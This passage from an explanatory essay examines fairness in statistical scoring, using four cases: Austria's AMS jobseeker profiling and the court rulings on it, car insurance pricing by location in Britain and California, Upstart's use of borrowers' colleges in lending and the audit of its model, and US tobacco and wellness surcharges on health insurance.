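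Age could also work in a jobseeker's favour. A healthy Austrian man of 49 with an apprenticeship, a steady record in services, one short spell of unemployment and a home in a type 1 district has a forecast of 71%, which puts him in the high group. When he turns 50, it falls to 58% and he moves into the middle group, where the AMS offers more support. The same deduction in the long-term forecast could push someone with worse prospects from the middle group into the low one. The agency told the Ombud that older people were over-represented in the low group.

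The AMS overruled the forecast for young people. It placed everyone under 18 in the middle group because the law requires them to be in education or training, and it barred anyone under 25 from the low group because the law guarantees them training. So a 24-year-old and a 58-year-old woman could have the same long-term forecast, but only the woman could be placed in the low group. Older people kept their own programmes and a reserved part of the budget, but the AMS was still discussing whether to use the forecasts in choosing among them.

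The system didn't recommend ways to get a better result, so nobody had to write an action set for it. But the rule that tied help to the score still involved a judgement about control. Under that rule, the AMS could offer a person less training because of her age, her health and the district she lived in. Many people would see these as circumstances outside her control and as reasons to give her more help.

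### The agency's defence and its critics

The AMS argued that a forecast has to describe the labour market as it is. In its reply to epicenter.works, it gave the example of a 52-year-old man who loses his job after a health crisis and can no longer work in his graduate profession. A forecast based only on his education and career would rate his chances as excellent. The AMS wrote that he would hardly feel taken seriously if the agency told him so.

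This is a better argument than it may first appear, because people with high forecasts got less help. A model that ignored age and illness would have overestimated this man's chances and given him very little help. Leaving out these markers of disadvantage would not have been fairer to him. But including them could also lower his forecast so far that he lost access to expensive training.

The AMS's second argument was that money was scarce. Allhutter and colleagues describe rising numbers of jobseekers, a stagnating budget and pressure from the government and the Court of Auditors to become more efficient. The AMS said that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve the chances of people in the high and low groups. If that is true, moving money from those groups to the middle group gets more people into work.

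The model predicted who would find a job. It did not estimate how much a course would help them, and a person with poor prospects may still benefit a great deal from one. To allocate training by its effect, the AMS would need to estimate each person's chances with the course and without it. Allhutter and colleagues report that Austria's Ombudsman Board, which hears complaints about public bodies, drew a further conclusion from the model's reported accuracy. If the AMS had correctly predicted that certain people would stay unemployed, then its support had failed to improve their prospects.

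By the agency's own account, up to 15 in 100 people whom the model rated below 25% at the start of unemployment did reach the long-term target. The AMS chose the cutoffs to keep errors at about this level and to put doubtful cases in the middle group, which limited the harm. But someone wrongly placed in the low group could still lose access to a course that would have suited her.

Allhutter and colleagues mainly object that the model turns past discrimination into a reason for less support. If employers avoid older applicants or people with illnesses, those groups find fewer jobs, the model gives them lower scores, and the AMS spends less on training them. Their prospects may then get worse, and the model's next yearly update would include those results. The AMS conceded that prejudices in the labour market also appear in the model, but said it had other programmes to counteract them. It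 had cited a policy of equal funding for men and women as a safeguard, but Allhutter and colleagues report that the policy was soon discontinued.

The treatment of care duties drew particular criticism. The developers counted them only for women, because their calculations showed no effect on men's chances of finding work. Under the published formula, a young Austrian father with compulsory schooling, a history of steady service work and a type 1 district has a 52% forecast chance of finding work. A mother with the same record has 45%, because the formula subtracts 0.14 points for being a woman and 0.15 for her care duties. This gap may accurately reflect how employers treat mothers and fathers, but it also puts into a public agency's files the assumption that having a child hurts only a mother's chances of finding work.

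It's less clear that women would have lost help as a result. The AMS told the Ombud that women were over-represented in the middle group and under-represented in the other two, and that the formulas gave women extra points in long spells of unemployment. The middle group was to get the most support, so many women might have gained from the system. The evidence that the scoring would have reduced people's access to training is stronger for older people than for women as a whole.

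The AMS stressed that its advisers would make the decisions and that the score was only a "second opinion". According to training slides from the AMS (2020), however, advisers could not overrule the fixed rules for young people and for people with a promised job, or a separate "perspective check" that reached a different result from theirs. For most jobseekers, though, how much the score mattered would depend on how often busy advisers were willing to disagree with it, a question the courts spent five years on.

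### Five years in court

On 16 August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using the system from 1 January 2021, when it was to become compulsory for advisers, unless the agency had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that profiling creates new information about a person and must be expressly permitted by statute. It also saw a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Only internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision, and the authority could not rule out that some would simply adopt the score.

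The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020, and the authority appealed. In May 2022, Eppel, Huemer and colleagues wrote in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* that the AMS still planned to introduce the score nationwide.

On 21 December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the lower court's judgment but agreed with much of it. The employment service act lists the kinds of data the AMS may process. JUSLINE's *§ 25 AMSG Datenverarbeitung*, an online copy of the provision, includes date of birth, sex and nationality. The judges held that this list, together with the agency's statutory task of finding people work, was a clear enough basis for estimating a jobseeker's prospects. They accepted the health data too, because the AMS processed only information about health conditions that limited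 the work a person could do.

Two weeks earlier, the European Court of Justice had ruled, in a case about Schufa's credit scores, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else's later decision depends heavily on it. The judges therefore held that leaving the final decision to an adviser was no longer enough to put AMAS outside Article 22. The lower court had to find out how much the score influenced advisers' decisions. If it was decisive, using AMAS would be unlawful without a rule that specifically allowed it, and the employment service act contained none.

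The Federal Administrative Court ruled in favour of the AMS on 1 September 2025. PPC Land reports that the court found advisers always interviewed jobseekers before assessing them, could correct the score, and had instructions to consider factors the model left out, such as motivation, debts and detailed qualifications. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and offices monitored whether advisers were accepting scores too routinely. The court concluded that advisers played a real part in the decision and that AMAS did not breach Article 22. It allowed no further ordinary appeal, although Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

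Both courts applied data protection law and settled that the AMS may use age, sex, health, care duties and the model's other inputs to estimate a person's prospects, and that advisers had enough freedom to depart from the estimate. They did not rule on whether it is fair to offer a woman less training because she is over 50, or whether counting care duties only for women is discrimination. In the 2023 judgment, the court noted that nobody had disputed that the data use was proportionate. In the 2025 case, the model's crude education scale came up mainly as something for advisers to correct.

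The AMS won its legal case too late to save the project. In The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said the ban had also covered storing the data, so in the autumn of 2020 the agency had to delete everything it had developed for AMAS. He put the loss at about €2.5 million. He said the AMS will not revive the system because too much time has passed and a system built now would probably use AI instead of regression. By then the agency already had a career chatbot online.

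## Car insurance prices and the choice of where to live

Like the Austrian score for jobseekers, the price of car insurance depends partly on where a person lives. A driver who pays more because of her address could in principle move, but whether the price seems fair depends partly on whether she could do so in practice.

### Why a careful driver pays for her street

To price a policy, an insurer estimates a year's claims by multiplying the chance of a claim by the average size of one, then adds its expenses and profit. It bases the estimate on the driver, the car and the area, and identifies the area by postcode in Britain and by ZIP code in the United States.

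Where someone lives predicts their claims because much of what happens to a car has little to do with its driver. Theft and collisions caused by other motorists are more common in some places than in others. University of Bristol researchers collected over 1,000 quotes for an imaginary 40-year-old woman with a five-year-old hatchback, changing only where she lived. According to Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change Policy Ideas to Tackle the Car Insurance Poverty Premium* (2025), her premium varied with local crime, the number of collisions and the ages of the people living nearby, and was 15–20% higher in more deprived areas.

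Here is how such a gap arises, with invented figures. Two women drive the same model of car the same distance each year, and neither has ever made a claim. In one woman's district, insurers receive 6 claims a year for every 100 cars, at an average of £5,000. In the other's, they receive 9, at an average of £5,500. The expected costs are

0.06 × £5,000 = £300

0.09 × £5,500 = £495

With £150 added for expenses and profit, the premiums are £450 and £645. The second woman's clean record doesn't help her much, because claims are rare. Even in her district, about 62% of average-risk drivers would go five years without a claim (0.91⁵ = 0.62).

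She could lower her bill by driving less, but so could the other woman. As long as they drive alike, only a move will close the £195-a-year gap between their bills. If moving costs her £2,000, she will need more than ten years to earn it back, and she will never do so if rent in the district with cheaper insurance is £17 a month higher, because the extra rent will exceed the saving.

### How California ranks the factors

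California's voters limited this kind of pricing in 1988, when they passed Proposition 103. The resulting section of the state's Insurance Code, which FindLaw reproduces, lists the factors that must determine a car insurance premium "in decreasing order of importance": the driver's safety record, the number of miles she drives in a year, and her years of driving experience. Any other factor must rank below these, have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss, and be approved by the insurance commissioner. Using a factor without approval counts as unfair discrimination under the law.

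Location is one of the optional factors. Insurers measure it in two parts: how often people in an area claim and how much the claims cost. The California Code of Regulations requires them to analyse the factors one at a time, starting with the three mandatory ones and ending with location. At each step, they remove the cost differences that earlier factors have explained.

Suppose drivers in one ZIP code cost 50% more to insure than average, and their worse safety records account for a 20% increase. Location then has to explain only the rest:

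1.50 / 1.20 = 1.25

A driver with a clean record pays 25% extra because of her ZIP code. An insurer that started with location would have added 50% to every bill in that ZIP code, including hers.

Ordering the analysis this way doesn't help if the place itself causes the extra cost, for instance through car theft. California Code of Regulations' *Section 2632.8* therefore also requires the insurer to calculate a weight for each factor, and the statute ranks location below all three mandatory factors. This ranking can keep the charge for an address below what the claims data alone would support. The California Department of Insurance's *1996 Bands Manual* describes the rules as an effort to reduce the role of territory.

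The manual exists because most insurers have too few customers in a single ZIP code to estimate its claims reliably. The state pools data from all insurers, and where even the pooled data are thin, it blends them with the rate for a larger surrounding territory. If a ZIP code's own record shows 8 claims per 100 cars, the territory's shows 5, and the ZIP code's record gets 60% of the weight, the blended rate is

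0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8

So a driver's premium can depend on accidents in neighbourhoods she never visits.

The ranking only partly follows what drivers control. A driver can be careful from now on, though she can't undo a crash. Her mileage depends on how far away her job is and whether a bus goes there. She can gain years of experience only by waiting, and someone who learns to drive at 45 will always have fewer than others her age. If the voters had ranked the factors by control, experience would probably have come below address, since people can move.

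The order fits better with the idea that people should pay mainly for their own driving. Customers in Britain seem to hold a similar view. In a survey for Fairer Finance's *Insurance industry's data driven pricing model faces public backlash*, 77% said it was fair to use driving experience and 85% said it was fair to use claims in which the driver was at fault, but most objected to the use of postcodes.

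### The dispute over postcodes in Britain

British insurers may price by postcode without any such ranking. In 2022 the charity Citizens Advice compared eight postcodes and found that people paid at least £280 more for car insurance in postcodes where many people of colour live than in mostly white ones. Differences in crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density did not explain the gap. The charity called this an ethnicity penalty, but noted that everyone in such a postcode pays the higher price, whatever their ethnicity.

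In The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*, the Association of British Insurers replied that insurers never use ethnicity and that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode pay the same if they are otherwise alike. That was true, but it didn't answer Citizens Advice's complaint, which was about the postcode. BBC Verify later collected quotes for one driver profile at 6,000 English addresses. Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* reported that the quotes were a third higher in some of the areas with the largest minority ethnic populations, after the journalists had taken crime and accident levels into account.

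The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), had data that the charity and the BBC lacked, including each insurer's own estimate of what a policy would cost in claims. In December 2025 its researchers Barakov, Barrett and colleagues published *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, an analysis of 6.1 million policies. They did not know customers' ethnicity, so they used the 2021 census to find the share of minority ethnic residents in each small area of 1,000 to 3,000 people. They then compared premiums after adjusting for expected claims, age, type of policy and whether the area was urban or rural. The last column of the table shows how much of the average premium remained unexplained, compared with an imaginary area where everyone is white.

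| Place | Minority ethnic share | Average premium | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

Before the adjustment, the difference for Luton was almost £300. Barakov and colleagues suggest that the remaining £28 could reflect operating costs, extra charges where insurers have little data, or risks that the estimates miss. A later Citizens Advice analysis of 20,495 debt clients found that people of colour paid £307 more on average. Barakov and colleagues criticise it for not accounting for claims or location.

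But the adjustment relies on the insurers' own estimates. If an insurer overestimated claims from an area, the resulting overcharge would look like a difference in risk. The researchers checked for this by comparing expected claims with the amounts insurers actually paid. The gap was about the same everywhere except in the tenth of areas with the highest minority share, where it was slightly larger. When they left out policies with no recorded payment, the pattern reversed. But payments were missing or zero for 53% of policies, and the areas that mattered most to the dispute were under-represented in the data. The check makes a large hidden overcharge unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

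The FCA concluded that differences in risk "overwhelmingly" explain the differences in price, and that the way to lower premiums in these areas is to lower the cost of claims. It wrote little in its study about whether a driver in Luton should have to pay for her neighbours' risks. Many people would say she should if she chose to live there.

### An experiment with moving house

An experiment in and around Seattle shows how much choice some families have about where they live. For *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, Bergman, Chetty and colleagues (2024) worked with two housing authorities that give low-income families vouchers towards their rent. The vouchers averaged $1,540 a month, and families could use them anywhere in the authorities' territory, but most voucher holders lived in neighbourhoods where children from poor families had grown up to earn relatively little.

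Families might have stayed in these neighbourhoods because they preferred to be near their jobs and relatives. They might not have known which other areas were better for their children. Or they might have wanted to leave but found no landlord who would take them.

The researchers randomly divided 425 families with a child under 15 into two groups. One got the usual briefing on how to use a voucher. The other also got help to move to "high-opportunity" areas, roughly the third of neighbourhoods where poor children had later done best. Staff called navigators spent about six hours with each family. They helped with applications, looked for homes, persuaded landlords to accept voucher holders, and paid deposits and fees when these would have prevented a move.

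Of the families without a navigator's help, 15.4% moved to a high-opportunity area, compared with 53.2% of those with it. About 87% of each group found a home somewhere with their voucher, so families without a navigator could move but had much less say in where they went.

A second trial, with 287 families, tested parts of the programme separately. Information combined with money for the move, an average of $1,090 per family that used it, raised the share by 8.9 percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance. A reduced version of the navigators' help raised it by 13.8 points and the full version by 40.8.

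Bergman and colleagues argue that if these families had hardly cared which area they lived in, and so needed only a little help to move, money should have persuaded them too, but it mostly didn't. In the first trial, 64% of families in the assisted group were "very satisfied" with their new neighbourhoods, compared with 46% of the others. Three years on, 59% of the assisted group lived in high-opportunity areas, compared with 22% of the others. These results are hard to explain unless barriers had been keeping many families out of places they would have preferred.

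In interviews, families described the barriers to moving. One couple had searched for about five months and spent $300 to $500 on application fees without finding a home. A mother called Nicole had four black marks on her credit history, and a leasing company accepted her only after she explained them in a "rental résumé" and agreed to a higher deposit. For someone like her, a bad credit record can block both a loan and a move that would lower her insurance bill.

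Nearly half of the families who got full help did not move to a high-opportunity area. Some may not have wanted to. In a survey before the first trial, only 53% of families said they would leave their neighbourhood if they got a voucher. The programme also cost about $2,670 per family upfront, and the housing authorities then paid about $230 a month more in rent for the assisted families because their homes were in more expensive areas. These families had a subsidy that most poor tenants lack.

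The researchers chose neighbourhoods for their effect on children and did not look at car insurance. Still, if $1,090 and a map led few families to move, saving a couple of hundred pounds a year on insurance probably won't lead many to move either.

### Who should pay for a risky area

Insurers' best argument for location pricing is that someone has to pay for the claims. If the two women in the earlier example paid the same premium, each would owe £547.50, and the woman in the quiet district would pay £97.50 a year towards the other's risk. She may be no richer than the other woman, and she didn't cause the thefts either. If only one insurer ignored location, it would lose her to a rival offering £450, and would then lose £97.50 on each customer like the woman who stayed. California avoids this problem by applying the same rules to every insurer, but its drivers in low-risk areas may still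 pay more than their own claims would justify.

The case against pricing by location is strongest for people who need a car and can't easily move. A premium based on accurate risks can still be more than they can afford. Citizens Advice's *Popping the Bonnet* reports that in 2022, 5% of the advisers surveyed had seen clients cancel their car insurance, and in 2023 more than half had. Someone who gives up her car may also lose her job. Accurate pricing also gives a driver no way to reduce the part of her premium that comes from other people's crimes and collisions.

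Citizens Advice proposed vouchers to help low-income households pay for car insurance. Vouchers would let insurers keep pricing by risk while spreading some of the cost more widely. The British government's motor insurance taskforce, which reported on 10 December 2025, considered vouchers, cheaper tariffs for poorer customers and state-backed reinsurance. It decided not to pursue any of them for now because they might distort the market, according to Insurance Business' *Motor insurance taskforce sets out claims-led reforms*. Financial Institutions News reported that the taskforce also noted that the FCA could limit the factors insurers use, but that the regulator would not intervene directly in pricing and doubted that such limits would lower premiums.

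In June 2026 James Daley, who runs the consumer group Fairer Finance, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that a new financial services bill had missed an opportunity to deal with the cost and pricing of car insurance. In a July letter to the committee, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up* (2026), Citizens Advice accepted that risk largely explained the price differences the FCA had studied. The charity was disappointed that nobody had then explored help for the people who pay the most, and it feared that AI and more personalised pricing would widen the gaps.

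## Lending by college: whether past education can count against a borrower

Upstart, an American company that runs an online platform for personal loans, included the applicant's college in the lending model it introduced in 2014. A borrower whose college makes her loan expensive cannot change where she studied, though she could at least consider moving if her address made her car insurance expensive.

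### How Upstart used education

Upstart set out to find good borrowers among people, such as young adults and recent immigrants, whom conventional lenders often refuse because their credit histories are short. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, monitored the company and wrote four reports. The first, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), describes how Upstart added applicants' degrees, colleges and jobs to the usual credit data. Algorithms then learned from earlier loans which combinations of facts predicted repayment. By 2020 the model had more than 1,500 variables. Welbeck and Kaufman (2020) list the applicant's area of study among the education data.

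Education mattered at two points. An applicant with no credit score could meet the minimum requirements by enrolling in an accredited degree programme or graduating from one. Upstart then used the applicant's college as a variable in its model, after sorting about 2,700 colleges into eight groups, mainly by their incoming students' average score on the SAT or ACT, the American admission tests. An applicant's group therefore depended mainly on her classmates' scores, whatever her own. More than 95% of historically Black colleges and universities, which opened before 1964 to educate Black Americans, fell into the bottom half.

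In 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart a "no-action letter", saying it had no present intention of bringing a discrimination case over the model. In return, Upstart sent the agency test results. According to the CFPB's 2019 summary, the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, and the approved loans had 16% lower annual percentage rates (APRs), a measure of a loan's yearly cost that includes fees. The increase in approvals was 23% to 29% for every race, ethnicity and sex tested. The CFPB did not repeat the analysis.

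These gains come from the model as a whole. The traditional model in the comparison was hypothetical, used only conventional data and involved no machine learning, according to the Chicago Fed's *Recent Fair Lending Developments*. Because Upstart had changed both the data and the algorithm, the 27% doesn't show how much education contributed, let alone how much the college groups did. To find out, the company would have to run its own model with and without the education data, and with and without the college groups.

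### The 2020 test

The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested how a borrower's college affected the quotes on Upstart's website. Its report *Educational Redlining* (2020) describes an invented applicant who was 24, lived in New York City and had a bachelor's degree. He had worked as an analyst for five months, earned $50,000 a year, had $5,000 in savings and wanted $30,000 to refinance his student loans. The Center changed only his college and published the results for New York University (NYU), for Howard University, which is historically Black, and for New Mexico State University, where most students are Hispanic.

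| College | APR | Upfront fee | Total repaid over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 |
| New Mexico State University | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard University | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

The Howard graduate would pay about $58 a month more than the NYU graduate, or roughly $3,500 over five years. Because the fee came out of the $30,000, he would also have $729 less to put towards his old loans. Over three years, the difference in repayments was only $583.

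Upstart replied that the Center had collected 26 quotes over two and a half months, using one real person's credit report. It said both the report and the model had changed during that time, and attributed about half of the price differences to those changes. The Center answered that the credit score had not changed in any relevant way during the period its findings covered. Relman Colfax took no side. Even by Upstart's account, those changes don't explain the other half, which is about $1,750 for the Howard graduate.

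The company also pointed out that the Howard graduate had received a better rate than about half of the 26 applicants. This weakens any claim that Upstart penalised Black colleges as such, though 26 quotes are too few to settle the matter. The finding that the college affected the price still stands. Finally, Upstart objected that no two real applicants would match on 1,500 variables. This is true but irrelevant, because the Center invented otherwise identical applicants to isolate the effect of the college.

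The test could not show whether Howard graduates with this record repay less reliably than NYU graduates. If they do, the higher price accurately reflected their risk. But American officials had already objected to similar practices. In 2007 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, criticised lenders for using the average default rate at a student's college, and compared this to refusing mortgages to whole neighbourhoods. In 2014 a federal bank regulator found that Sallie Mae Bank had broken the Equal Credit Opportunity Act by using those rates, and barred it from continuing.

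### New groups and an outside monitor

In 2020, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by test scores and grouped them by their graduates' average income instead. It did so under pressure from senators, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. It also adjusted the incomes for what it called minority-serving institutions, meaning colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group.

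Suppose graduates of these institutions earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above the average for its kind. Upstart would rank it level with another college that is 10% above the average for the rest:

50,000 × 1.10 = 55,000

The adjustment stops Upstart from ranking minority-serving colleges lower as a group. But New Mexico State would not qualify for it, because only about 59% of its students were Hispanic, according to the Center's published figures. The price of an applicant's loan also still depended on her classmates, though now on their salaries.

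In December 2020 Upstart and the two organisations appointed Relman Colfax to test the revised model, so the firm never tested the version that had produced the quotes for Howard and NYU.

It first looked for close proxies, variables that improve a prediction only or mainly because they indicate a trait such as race. It found no good evidence of proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. But it examined variables one at a time, so it could not rule out that the algorithm was combining several into a proxy.

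The firm then compared approval rates. If a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, the ratio is

0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88

Relman Colfax treated a ratio below 0.90 as serious, and the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Price differences were too small to meet its standard for concern. The ratio doesn't adjust for income or credit history and covers the whole model, so it can't be used to tell whether the college groups caused the gap. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge" and blamed decades of racial inequality, including in credit scores.

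An approval gap alone was not illegal. Under disparate impact doctrine, a practice that harms a protected group more than others is lawful if it serves a legitimate business need and no less discriminatory practice would serve that need equally well. The monitors therefore looked for a model that did less harm. Relman Colfax described two candidates in its third report (2022), and the table compares them with Upstart's existing model using the company's own error score.

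| | Added error | Loans accepted by applicants | Expected profit for banks and investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 4.8 points | +3.7% | −3.6% |
| Model 4 | 15.3 points | +10.5% | −12.2% |

Model 4 would have brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90, but the firm considered it too inaccurate to recommend. Model 2 would have narrowed the gap less, but its added error was smaller than the uncertainty in the existing model's score, which the firm estimated at about 10 points, or 5 by a stricter calculation. The profit figures assume that the existing model's forecasts are correct, although the firm's analysis suggested that the model predicted too many defaults.

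Upstart updated its model before the firm finished its work, so the firm recommended a way to choose future models rather than recommending Model 2. Upstart adopted most of the advice, including the 0.90 threshold and testing before every update, but it rejected the firm's standard for deciding when a fairer model is accurate enough.

Upstart and the monitors at Relman Colfax disagreed about how to compare two uncertain scores. Suppose the existing model's error varies by 10 points from one batch of loans to the next, and the fairer model does 4 points worse on nearly every batch. Upstart compared the models directly, which would make the fairer one clearly worse. Relman Colfax would accept the fairer model because its error fell within the existing model's normal range. Upstart argued that it depends on outside banks and investors, who care a great deal about accuracy. The monitors replied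 that a small loss of accuracy on test data may mean little in practice. In one experiment, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the years used to train it but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. The monitors interpreted this result cautiously because they had used some later data to design the model.

Relman Colfax's final report (2024) recorded an impasse with Upstart. The firm conceded that a court might agree with Upstart. But developers build the existing model to maximize its score on the chosen accuracy measure, so a fairer model will usually score slightly worse. A company that accepts no loss of accuracy will rarely adopt a fairer model, and its search for alternatives may become "window-dressing".

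### What changed by 2026

As of the final report in March 2024, Upstart's model still used the college a borrower attended, with the income groups and the adjustment for minority-serving institutions. The CFPB had ended its special arrangement with the company, a no-action letter, in June 2022. Upstart had requested this because it wanted to change its models.

The law then became more favourable to lenders. A rule issued on 22 April 2026 states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). It took effect on 21 July (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but under the rule the Act no longer requires lenders to look for a fairer model, even if it would be only slightly less accurate. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped bringing disparate-impact cases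 (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

Mortgage lenders still face such claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some states, including New Jersey, have their own rules. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the effects will be largest elsewhere, including in personal loans, which Upstart built its platform for. The change may not last, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community lenders and developers sued to overturn the rule on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The Legal Defense Fund, which helped set up the monitoring of Upstart, represents the plaintiffs.

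### A choice made at eighteen

Researchers who label education as a feature that can only rise mean its level. A 35-year-old graduate could also study a new subject, though a second degree might cost her tens of thousands of dollars. But the college she attended at eighteen is immutable. The group Upstart puts that college in is mutable but not actionable, because it depends on other graduates' incomes.

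Suppose that a 35-year-old woman went to the public college nearest her parents' house because she could live at home. She could choose only among colleges that admitted her and that she could afford and reach, though a lender might argue that having a choice makes her college a fairer basis for pricing a loan than her race or age. The Student Borrower Protection Center quotes testimony to Congress that people's education is most strongly linked to their parents' education. It also reports that 56% of Latino students and 44% of Black students attend two-year public colleges, compared with 39% of white students. These colleges are cheap and local, but attending one can make borrowing more expensive. At the average of Wells Fargo's advertised rates, a community college student would have paid $1,134 more on a $10,000 loan than a student at a four-year university.

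Upstart argues that education data help people whom conventional lenders turn away. The Howard graduate may well have been one of them. He had been in his job for five months, so a traditional lender might have refused him or charged him more than 21.29%. Both Upstart and the Center could be right, because Upstart compared its customers with people facing a traditional lender, while the Center compared Upstart's customers with one another. A model can help everyone and still help NYU graduates most, and Relman Colfax warned that wider access to credit can increase inequality in this way.

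Still, helping people with short credit histories may not require ranking their colleges. Upstart's minimum requirements let applicants without a credit score qualify through any accredited degree programme. The published results don't show how many of these applicants would lose a loan if the company still considered level of education but stopped grouping colleges. If very few would, the case for the groups is weak, but if many would, removing the groups could hurt the people the critics want to protect, because the model would rely more on credit scores, which put a disproportionate share of Black and Hispanic borrowers in the lowest tenths.

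The argument about short credit histories no longer works for the woman of 35 if she has been borrowing and repaying since college. Her college might still improve the forecast a little, and other borrowers might pay slightly more if the lender ignored it. But the lender can judge her by her own repayment record. It could consider college only for applicants with little credit history, and stop once they have several years of repayments on file.

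## Smoking, weight and insurance: when health is treated as a choice

A smoker can quit, at least in principle, whereas a woman of 35 can't change which college she attended. American health insurance law puts a lot of weight on that possibility of quitting. Under the Affordable Care Act (ACA) of 2010, insurers that sell policies to individuals may not charge sick people more than healthy ones. They may vary premiums only by area, age, family size and tobacco use, and they may charge tobacco users up to 50% more, as *Trends over time in enrollment in non-group health insurance plans* explains. So the woman of 58 from the opening section would pay nothing extra for her diabetes but could pay much more if she smoked.

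### What insurers and employers may charge

Government subsidies help many people pay for individual policies but don't cover the tobacco surcharge, according to *Tobacco use and health insurance literacy among vulnerable populations*. Suppose a policy costs $6,000 a year and a subsidy pays $5,000 of it. A non-smoker pays $1,000. A smoker who faces the full surcharge pays

1,000 + 0.5 × 6,000 = 4,000

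Employers' health plans also may not charge staff according to their health, but they may offer rewards through a wellness programme, meaning one that promotes health or prevents disease. Avoiding a surcharge counts as a reward, so the law treats a discount for non-smokers and a penalty for smokers the same way. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *45 CFR § 146.121* (2022), limits rewards tied to health to 30% of the cost of covering one employee, including the employer's share, or 50% if the extra 20 percentage points concern tobacco. In one of the regulation's examples, a policy costs $6,000, of which the worker pays $1,500. The limits are then $1,800 and $3,000, so the maximum tobacco surcharge would triple the worker's own bill to $4,500.

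The same rules restrict pricing based on fitness trackers or predictive models. An insurer can't base an individual's health premium on her step count or on a forecast of her medical bills, because neither is on the ACA's list of permitted factors. An employer may reward walking, and could use a tracker to check it, but the reward must stay within the 30% limit.

Life insurance falls outside these rules. Life insurers commonly set prices by smoking, weight and medical history, and John Hancock offers savings to customers who share fitness tracker data. A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers from using outside consumer data or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, disability and other protected traits. Life insurers can still generally charge more for an illness the customer could not have prevented.

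### What happens when someone misses a target

An employer that sets health targets must give some people another way to earn the reward, which the law calls a "reasonable alternative standard". If the programme requires an activity, such as walking, the employer owes an alternative only to people for whom the activity is medically inadvisable or unreasonably difficult because of a medical condition. If the programme requires a result, such as not smoking, the employer owes an alternative to everyone who misses it, whatever the reason.

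Suppose the 58-year-old woman works for an employer that gives a $600 discount to staff with a body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) of 26 or lower. Her BMI is 31. The steps below follow an example in the regulation.

1. The employer tells her that she has missed the target and that she can earn the discount another way. It may not demand a doctor's statement first.
2. It offers her a programme of walking for 150 minutes a week. If she completes it, she gets the whole $600, even if her weight stays the same.
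3. Her diabetes has damaged the nerves in her feet, and she asks for something else. Because walking is an activity, the employer may now ask her doctor to confirm the problem, if it is reasonable to think that the request calls for medical judgement.
4. Her doctor recommends a different plan. The employer must accommodate it or waive the condition, but if it accepts the plan, she gets the discount only by following it.

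A statement from an employee's doctor changes what she has to do but doesn't automatically excuse her from all requirements. The employer can't insist on its medical adviser's plan if her doctor states that it is wrong for her.

The Code of Federal Regulations also limits how demanding an alternative can be. The employer has to find and pay for any course it requires, and it can't require an hour's class every night. Nor can the employer replace a BMI target of 30 with one of 31 on the same date, but it can ask for a small reduction over a year. A smoker who completes a course on quitting avoids the surcharge for that year even if she still smokes, and the employer has to give her another chance the next year. The federal agencies defended this approach in 2013, noting that "overcoming an addiction sometimes requires a cycle of failure and renewed effort" (quoted in Courthouse News).

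Non-medical reasons count for much less. A worker with two jobs and a sick parent may have no time to walk 150 minutes a week. She could argue that the programme takes an unreasonable amount of time, but she can't get a second alternative with a doctor's statement, because her problem is a lack of time.

### The lawsuits over tobacco surcharges

Workers have filed more than 80 lawsuits over tobacco surcharges, over 30 of them since January 2026, according to Groom Law Group's *Has the Wave of Tobacco Premium Surcharge Suits Hit a Wall* (2026). Most concern whether a worker who completes a course partway through the year should get back what she has already paid. At Ascension, a health-care system, the surcharge was $750 a year, and a worker could end it by completing four telephone coaching sessions. If she finished at the end of June, she would avoid the remaining $375 but would not recover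 the $375 she had already paid.

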